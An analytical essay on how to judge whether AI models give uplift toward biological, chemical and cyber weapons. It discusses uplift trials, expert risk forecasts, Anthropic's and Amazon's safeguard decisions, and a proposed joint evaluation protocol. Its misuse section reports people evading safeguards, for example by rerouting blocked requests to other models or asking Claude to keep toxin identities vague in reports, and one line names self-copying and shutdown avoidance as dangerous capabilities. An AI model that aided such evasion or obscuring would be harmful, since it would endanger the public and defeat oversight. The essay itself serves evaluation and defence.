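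*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* tries to give realistic numbers. It supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase would mean about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or a loss of about $100 billion. These figures imply that an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

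On these figures, a company that saw only a 1% chance that its model had such abilities would still face an expected loss of $1 billion a year. It could reasonably pay for safeguards while believing that the model was probably harmless. But the estimates rest on historical cases, expert opinion and comparisons with similar events, so they are much less certain than the arithmetic makes them look.

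### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it applied stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, without having determined whether the model required them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied them because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 could give such help.

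The test results conflicted. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said that Opus 4 did substantially better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on long virology tasks, and that Opus 4 matched or beat people on three of four parts of LAB-Bench. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, written by staff at the consultancy Deloitte, Opus 4 beat experts on only 17, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7 and a threshold of 27 set by Anthropic. Human graders scored the answers, and Anthropic considered the result unreliable. The Virology Capabilities Test could not show whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards, because Sonnet 3.7, which did not need them, had already outscored the experts.

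Anthropic also had results from its bioweapon-planning trial. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had eight to ten people, who got up to two days to write a plan. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The control group scored 25%, which implies scores of about 63% and 43% for the Claude groups. Both ratios were far below Anthropic's fivefold threshold.

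Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) adds that the plans written with Claude had substantially fewer critical failures. It also describes a 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people carried out basic procedures, that found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many believe, but such a small test of basic procedures is weak evidence for that.

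None of this shows that Opus 4 could help a novice make a weapon, but the safeguards had fairly small drawbacks. The main one was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check requests and answers and block a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The classifiers used a moderate amount of extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, though vetted scientists could get exemptions. Anthropic also strengthened its protection against theft of the model. The company could remove the new measures if further tests showed they were unnecessary, and it wanted practice running them before a later model needed them.

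Ho and Berg can therefore consistently hold that the tests were weak and that the precaution was largely justified. Weak evidence of danger can justify acting when the possible loss is enormous and the response imposes little burden and is reversible. The IPCC reasoned similarly when it described a low-likelihood collapse of the ice sheets instead of leaving it out.

If a company's only argument is "we could not rule it out", that argument might justify anything, because nobody can ever completely rule out a danger. Doubt about Opus 4 was a good reason to add a filter, but it would have been a much weaker reason to cancel the model, because cancelling would have cost far more. Anthropic also distinguished between models, judging that Sonnet 4 was not close enough to the threshold to need the same protection. Ho and Berg quote the company as saying that it relied on a probabilistic model to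 estimate what its trial meant for the real world. If companies published the probabilities and costs behind such decisions, critics could say which ones they disputed.

The Active Site trial later found that AI models from that period, including Opus 4, did not help more novices complete the trial's core tasks. Anthropic did not have this result in May, so the result does not make its decision then a mistake. If the company had stopped improving its models, the result would have been a reason to reconsider the safeguards.

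### From trial data to a verdict

Amazon and Nemesys Insights tried to set the burden of proof before running a trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* first defines the participants and the attacks they plan. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant university course but not completed a degree in the field, and the attacks must aim to cause at least 100 casualties. In all, 527 participants wrote plans.

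The framework then applies four tests. The first, for material uplift, requires the model to improve the plans by at least 10% of the scale on at least one measure. The improvement must be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, both for people who had the model from the start and for people who used it to revise a plan. In the second test, experts must judge the model's teaching to be as good as a specialist's in at least 10% of cases. The third requires technical instructions in more than 70% of the sessions. The fourth compares the experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success with the record of real plots. A model counts as providing uplift only if it exceeds the threshold on every test.

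The model passed the instruction test for every kind of weapon. It did as follows on the others, with thresholds in brackets:

| Weapon | Material uplift | Expert-level teaching (10%) | Chance of delivering the weapon or material | Chance of mass casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
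| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% (17%) | Not assessed |

In response to the radiological result, Amazon trained the model to resist the kinds of requests that had helped participants and updated its content filter. It then repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. Outsiders can follow every step from the data to the decision, which they could not do with Anthropic's trial.

The rules still contain judgements about inductive risk. Technical experts put the chance that a biological plan would cause mass casualties at 2.6%, while experts in terrorism and security put it at 19.6%. The framework uses the lower figure, which is below the 4% threshold. Using the average, about 11%, would have exceeded the threshold by a wide margin but not changed the verdict, because the model gave no material uplift in biology. Using the lower estimate, correcting for multiple comparisons and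 requiring a model to exceed every threshold all reduce false alarms but also miss more real dangers. In 2025, Anthropic made the opposite choice, accepting more false alarms in order to miss fewer dangers.

The historical thresholds are harder to defend. A biological plan needs a 26% chance of delivery to count as reliable, and a radiological plan only 7%, because a larger share of past biological plots reached delivery. But the decision rule would usually set a lower threshold for the weapon that could do the most damage. The historical data are also sparse. None of the 89 biological plots in the database caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the 4% threshold on four plots that caused ten or more.

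### What experts think the risk is

The decision rule requires a probability, which for events this rare comes mainly from expert opinion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

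The survey also asked about safeguards. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would prevent most of the extra risk, but AI companies could provide only the first.

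The survey covers epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so a rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a figure ten times as high because it assumes a larger epidemic.

Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Parry and colleagues, who began their survey after August 2025, found a median risk estimate of 0.3%, lower than the 1.5% that the earlier experts had given for the case where AI reached that level. The surveys do not necessarily conflict, because Parry and colleagues asked different people a slightly different question, and AI companies had added safeguards by then. Still, it would be wrong to quote 1.5% as the experts' current estimate just because o3 met that condition.

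A median also doesn't show how much forecasters disagree. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. If the loss averted were $100 billion, safeguards would be worth $5 million at the bottom of that range and $1 billion at the top. Forecasters who agreed on every cost could therefore still make opposite decisions. The range narrowed considerably in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial result, so some may have just moved towards the group.

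These surveys are more useful for showing how far evidence should change a decision. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so they thought a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk. Vaguer surveys cannot support this kind of reasoning. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or that it will within two to three years. This result does not separate current from future risk, and it gives no probability.

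### When the tests keep getting harder

When models began to beat virologists on biology tests, many evaluators said a high score proved little and wrote harder tests. Critics say this could continue until a model passes every available test and managers still consider the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

The reply is that the easier tests were only meant to rule out a danger. When a model does well on one, the company loses that reassurance and should raise its estimate of the risk, even before anyone has written a harder test. Anthropic acted on this reasoning with Opus 4. It also took only weak reassurance from a test of creative biology on which its new models did about as well as the old one. It warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold.

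This reply works only if passing the easier test has consequences. A company that discards each test once its models pass it, and changes nothing else, deserves the complaint. So does anyone who dismisses every trial that finds no uplift by saying that newer models are better. SecureBio's researchers had a stronger argument about the Active Site trial because they checked newer models for the mistakes that had misled novices.

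Both sides could answer the charge by stating in advance which result would change their decision. The forecasters did something similar when they estimated the risk for different trial results, but they did not have to act on their estimates. Amazon came closer, because it set its thresholds before the trial and changed its model when the model exceeded them.

### Evidence from use

SecureBio ranks real attacks and near misses above any test. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described five cases in which people had used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published such evidence before:

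- A platform gave virologists covert access to AI models. One request concerned a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Claude's safeguards blocked the request, and the platform sent similar ones to a competitor's model.
- A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models.
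- A customer of another reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. It took about an hour, and the safeguards did not block it because the project focused on weakening the virus.
- A researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to develop medicines such as painkillers.
- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

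Anthropic withheld the researchers' names and countries and did not claim that they intended harm. The New York Times kept that uncertainty in its headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, but Engadget's headline, *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*, made a stronger claim than Anthropic had. The same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and even the scientists may not know which. Most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

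Even knowing a user's intention would not show how much Claude had contributed. There was no control group of the same scientists working without Claude, and they already had training, colleagues and in some cases laboratories. A grant application written in an hour might bring an experiment forward by months or make no difference. Blocked requests show what people wanted, but not how useful the answers would have been. When users switch between several companies' models, each company sees only part of the work.

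Anthropic judged its contribution in the bird flu case to be mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. It based this judgement partly on what it knew about the abilities of the two weak models involved, which is the kind of capability evidence that real-world cases are supposed to check.

Anthropic chose the five cases as notable examples from those it had detected, so they are not a representative sample either. It also examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic concluded that the cases did not show an imminent threat from Claude's help, but did show that researchers linked to such states routinely evade its controls to use its models for work with both peaceful and harmful applications.

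That modest conclusion matters for the threat model because the people in these cases were working scientists, whereas the Active Site trial and Amazon's framework tested novices. Amazon's framework excludes trained people on the grounds that they could already plan an attack without AI. That exclusion makes sense for measuring whether a model creates new attackers, but it leaves out the help a model might give to an existing state programme.

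The cases also give some evidence of how much loss safeguards prevent. In the bird flu case, the safeguards left the researcher with much weaker help. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the platform could switch to another company's model, so the benefit of Anthropic's safeguards depended on how much that model would help.

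## How to design joint evaluations in biology, cyber and chemistry

Experts who first discuss a test after seeing the result can usually interpret the result to fit the view they already held. This is harder if sceptics and worriers design the test together and write down beforehand what each result would change, an approach psychologists call adversarial collaboration.

### Opponents who design a study together

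In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. It suits disputes in which each side runs its own studies and criticizes the other's, because people who helped choose a test can't easily blame it for an unwelcome result.

*An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (Bowes et al., 2025) addressed a long dispute about political belief. Some psychologists think conservatives are slower than liberals to change their minds in response to evidence, some think people at both extremes are slower, and others see no difference between left and right. Researchers from the rival camps agreed on a measure of how far people update their beliefs, then ran two preregistered American studies with 6,181 participants in all. The effects were very small and varied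 with the measure of ideology, which favored no camp and gave all of them less reason to make strong claims.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried the method on AI risk in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments were not the reason their estimates changed.

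The two groups also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds, and wanted ones that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. But the institute expected resolving one of the top cruxes to narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said demonstrations would shift their views. The worriers mostly wanted to know how alignment research would go.

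The institute thinks misunderstanding explains little of the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of its post partly disagreed, because the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the worriers' own list. Either way, a question about the year 2100 was a hard place to start. A much narrower question is whether a beginner can complete a laboratory task with a model's help, which a trial can answer within months.

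### What existing guidance covers

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three kinds of assessment that AI companies use. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one the company has already judged safe. If the new model does better, the company can run a bottleneck assessment, which tests a skill that experts consider an obstacle for attackers. In a threat simulation, the most extensive of the three, people use harmless substitutes to attempt a long stretch of an attack, some with the model's help and some without it.

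The Forum acknowledges that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that testing models one at a time can miss the threat from an attacker who combines two models with different strengths. It also acknowledges that a simulation gives participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

Government guidance is narrower. *Best Practice* (2026), published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated tests. This network of government institutes, which first met in San Francisco in 2024 under another name, asks evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and warns that automation favours skills a machine can easily score. Its guidance omits uplift studies and the interpretation of results, where the groups in this dispute disagree most. NIST, the American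 measurement agency, announced a draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that does cover analysis and reporting, but also only for automated benchmarks.

RAND has suggestions for both benchmarks and uplift studies, from design to documentation. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step protocol for AI evaluations, requires testers to register their plan and justify any departure from it. A team could use these documents to run a sound test, but the documents would be little help to teams that disagree about what the result will mean.

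### A protocol in eight steps

None of these documents combines all the steps below. Steps marked "Inferred" rest on the precedents in psychology, climate science and medicine rather than on a published proposal for AI.

| Step | What the groups do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Agree on the attacker's skills and resources and the harm they fear | Published |
| Sealed readings | Separately write down what each possible result would mean | Partly published |
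| Common core | Give every model the same few automated tests | Inferred |
| Human baselines | Give the same tests to people | Published |
| Anchor trial | Run an occasional trial to learn what the core scores mean in practice | Published |
| Dissent | Print disagreements about the result in the report | Published |
| Outside check | Let an independent body see withheld material and repeat part of the work | Partly published |
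| Expiry | Set a date or event after which nobody should rely on the result | Partly published |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* already asks companies to report the threat model, the human baselines and any dissent, and to let a third party vouch for any information they withhold. Repeating part of the evaluation would go beyond these requests. METR and the Frontier Model Forum both recommend running occasional trials to check the results of cheaper tests.

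Sealed readings go further than anything in the guidance, since STREAM and PREP-Eval ask the people running a test, but not their critics, to commit themselves in advance. Parry and colleagues came closer by collecting forecasts before the Active Site results were known, but the forecasters hadn't designed the trial and had no decision to make based on it.

Biologists may object to the first step. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that evaluations should assess capabilities rather than particular pathogens or threat scenarios, because nobody can predict exactly how an attacker will misuse biology. They also note that existing studies make different assumptions about which threats matter. The groups can address both points by specifying the attacker's skills and resources and the scale of harm, while leaving the choice of organism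 open.

The common core is modeled on CMIP's small set of compulsory experiments. It also has to reconcile evaluators, who want identical conditions for every model, with safety researchers, who want each model's best performance. The International Network offers a sensible compromise in which graders should always apply the same scoring rules, but testers can adapt the prompts to each model when measuring the most it can do.

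### A worked example in biology

Suppose a company is about to release a new model. Weapons scholars, safety researchers and trial methodologists agree to consider an attacker who has taken a few university biology courses, has a modest budget and no mentor, and wants to start an outbreak. The figures in this example are invented.

They plan a trial of 300 people with that background. Half get the model and the internet, and the other half get only the internet. Everyone attempts a series of stages with a harmless organism. Each stage uses what the last one produced, because weapons scholars give little weight to stages done separately.

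The groups then agree that the model would matter for safety if it raised the share of people who finish by 10 percentage points. This gives three possible results. The 95% confidence interval for the rise can lie wholly below 10 points, include 10, or lie wholly above it. If nine of the 150 people without the model finish (6%), the results could look like this:

- 12 people with the model finish (8%). The interval runs from −4 to 8 points, so it lies below the line.
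- 24 finish (16%). The interval runs from 3 to 17, so it includes the line.
- 45 finish (30%). The interval runs from 16 to 32, so it lies above the line.

If the model made no difference, a trial of this size would give an interval below the line about 95% of the time.

Each group now records its interpretation of the evidence without showing it to the other. The weapons scholars and the safety researchers also estimate the chance that, in a given year, someone will start an outbreak with help from such a model. The scholars' initial estimate is 0.1%, and the safety researchers' is 1%.

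| Interval for the rise | Weapons scholars | Safety researchers | Trial methodologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 points | Lack of practical skill still stops most novices. Estimate falls to 0.08% | Benchmarks exaggerated the help that novices get. Estimate falls to 0.6% | A rise of 10 points is unlikely for similar people and models |
| Includes 10 points | AI may help with some stages. Estimate rises to 0.12% | The evidence is weak, but safeguards should stay. Estimate remains 1% | The trial cannot settle the question and needs more people |
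| Above 10 points | A mentor matters less than they thought. Estimate rises to 0.36% | The model needs strong safeguards, and nobody should be able to download it. Estimate rises to 2% | The effect is real for this task, and another team should repeat the trial |

Simple arithmetic can expose a careless reading. A group's current estimate should equal the average of its later estimates, weighted by how likely it thinks each result is:

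current estimate = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃

Each q is the chance of a result, and each p is the estimate after it. The safety researchers give the three results chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, so their average estimate is 0.5 × 0.6% + 0.3 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% = 1%. The scholars give them chances of 80%, 15% and 5%, which brings their average to 0.1%. If a group's estimate would go up after every result, the group has made a mistake, because its current estimate should already be higher.

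The two groups can also use the sealed numbers to check whether the trial could settle the decision. Suppose both accept that safeguards are justified if the yearly chance is above 0.25%. At present the safety researchers would add them and the scholars would not. A result above the line would put both groups' estimates above 0.25%, although the estimates would still be more than fivefold apart. After either of the other results, the groups would still disagree about whether to add safeguards.

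The groups would therefore agree only if the trial produced a result that the scholars consider 5% likely and the safety researchers 20% likely. The trial would still help to calibrate the automated tests. But before paying for it, the groups should ask the safety researchers what would bring them below 0.25%. If they worry mostly about trained biologists, no trial of novices can reassure them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting studies of expert uplift now, because they will be much harder to design.

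Meanwhile, the company runs the common core of three tests, which cover troubleshooting, planning, and answering badly worded questions like those beginners ask. It gives the same tests to the previous model, the best downloadable model, specialists and novices. The trial's internet-only group provides a baseline that stays the same across releases, and comparison with the downloadable model shows how much this release would add to what anyone can already get.

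Suppose the interval includes 10 points. One safety researcher thinks participants gave up on the model after a few early mistakes, and expects practised users to gain more from it. The report includes that objection next to the main conclusion, along with the evidence that would test it. A government institute then counts the results again from the laboratory notebooks and reruns the core of the evaluation with questions the company has never seen.

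The recount is worthwhile because about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code, according to a finding cited in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. The private questions could follow the example of a NIST programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it has begun with image analysis (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*).

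The groups agree that a reassuring result lapses after six months, or sooner if a new model beats the tested one on the core by a set margin. The six-month limit matters even if no better model appears because, the Frontier Model Forum warns, users often find ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release. The groups should drop an alarming result only if they find an error in it or if people without the model catch up with those who have it.

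### Cyber evaluations need defended targets

In cyber, a model can attempt the real task, so the hardest disagreement is about the target, especially what counts as "hardened".

A joint cyber evaluation should settle that definition first. The groups would agree on which protections are switched on, whether defenders respond to alarms, how many attempts the model gets and whether detection ends an attempt. They could then record and seal their interpretations of three possible results: the model takes over the network unnoticed, it succeeds only when nobody responds, or it fails. Someone protecting a small company with no security staff might find the second result as worrying as the first, while a bank with a security team on duty all night could reasonably worry less.

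Trials with people still help show who gains from AI. In the RAND trial for the British institute, Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in an attack. They call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people the basic skills or the motivation to carry on. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. The trial therefore measured models with working safeguards, while AISI switched the safeguards off for Zero Energy. A common protocol would have to specify whether safeguards are on or off, or test both. Aguirre and colleagues call for standardised uplift benchmarks that focus on the tasks where attackers most often get stuck.

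Cyber results should also expire sooner than biological ones. At the pace of progress AISI has measured, a reassuring result could be badly out of date within six months. Repeating the test is fairly cheap because the testers don't have to recruit anyone. Cyber may also be the easiest field for companies to start with. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) was the first report in its series on safety frameworks to focus on a single kind of risk.

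### Why chemistry needs its own evaluations

Chemistry has had much less separate attention. The Frontier Model Forum has workstreams on AI and biology, cyber and nuclear risks, but none on chemistry. As of July 2026, its *Publications* page lists several documents on biology alone, but chemistry appears only in documents that also cover other weapons. Model reports often combine biology and chemistry, and Reed and colleagues scored both under the single heading "ChemBio".

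Chemistry also has fewer public tests. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) used the WMDP benchmark, which has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Amazon added a test in which models had to recognise chemicals from images of their structure, judge the hazard, and then answer or refuse. This is a useful check on a finished product, but a good score depends partly on refusing the right questions, so it doesn't show how much dangerous chemistry the model knows.

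Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to begin with pathogens that could cause a pandemic, because a toxin harms only the people exposed to it. This is a defensible reason to test biology first, but it doesn't make a biology result informative about chemistry.

The best published evidence against substituting results in biology for results in chemistry, or the reverse, comes from *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, which tested one model in both fields with the same method. Experts judged the model's teaching to be as good as a specialist's far more often in chemistry than in biology. In chemistry, the model did not improve the science in people's plans, but when people used it to revise a plan, it improved the operational side by nearly enough to count as material uplift. The researchers conclude that "each domain must be evaluated independently".

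That study had 137 participants in chemistry, but they only wrote plans. The researchers also gave them an agent, a target and a budget of $7,500, so the study provides little evidence about choosing an agent or obtaining materials. Active Site, Los Alamos and Anthropic all ran their laboratory studies in biology, and no comparable laboratory trial in chemistry appears to have been published. People also use evidence from chemistry to support claims about biology. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), for example, rests part of its case on a bomb-maker's chemistry.

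A joint chemical evaluation would keep the eight steps but change the trial. Aum Shinrikyo's chemists failed at bulk production, so the trial should measure whether AI helps people scale up production. Participants could make a small quantity of a harmless compound and then a larger one, with and without the model. The researchers would record the amount, purity and time at each scale. Separately, chemical suppliers and inspectors could judge whether they would have questioned the participants' orders. This design is an inference from the historical record and from what inspectors look for, and nobody has tested it.

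The sealed readings should treat planning and production separately. If a model greatly improved plans but made no difference to production of the larger batch, an inspector might conclude that controls on materials were still working. A safety researcher might accept that and still want safeguards, because Aum killed people with a small quantity.

### Objections

At the Active Site trial's cost per participant, the 300-person trial in the example would cost about $3.7 million, and each field would need its own trial. Few companies would pay that for every model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using such studies occasionally to assess the general risk from AI, then applying the result to representative models. If several companies shared one trial a year in each field, the cost would be modest by their standards. To ease the shortage of people who can run trials, GovAI recommends pooling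 efforts to build dedicated teams.

Speed is a more serious problem. A company can run the common core in the few weeks before a release, and if the groups have already sealed their readings, nobody has to negotiate what the scores mean. But the trial will nearly always use an older model, so the protocol helps people interpret evidence faster but doesn't produce the best evidence any sooner. GovAI advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows that they urgently need them, which is good advice whatever protocol they use.

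Some experts may be impossible to persuade. The forecasters in 2023 were capable and worked hard, but they hardly changed their estimates. The protocol can still work in such cases, because two groups can make the same decision while holding very different estimates. If a group can't name any result that would change its mind, the others at least learn not to design trials to convince it. A group may also break its commitment and blame the trial afterwards. Publishing the sealed readings would make this embarrassing but could not prevent it.

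The protocol's main weakness is that it can produce false consensus. In the 2023 project, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds, so participants may follow their own side as much as the evidence. The choice of participants also matters. The worried participants were recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the wider effective altruism community. Each side should choose its own representatives, and the report should include every participant's estimate from before the discussion.

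Agreeing on a test can also spread one mistake to everyone who uses it, as the faulty ozone file did among climate modellers. Private questions from an outside body reduce that risk if the people who wrote the core did not also write them. Finally, a company may present its critics' participation as approval of its model. The critics should insist that the report say they agreed to the method and took no part in the decision to release the model.
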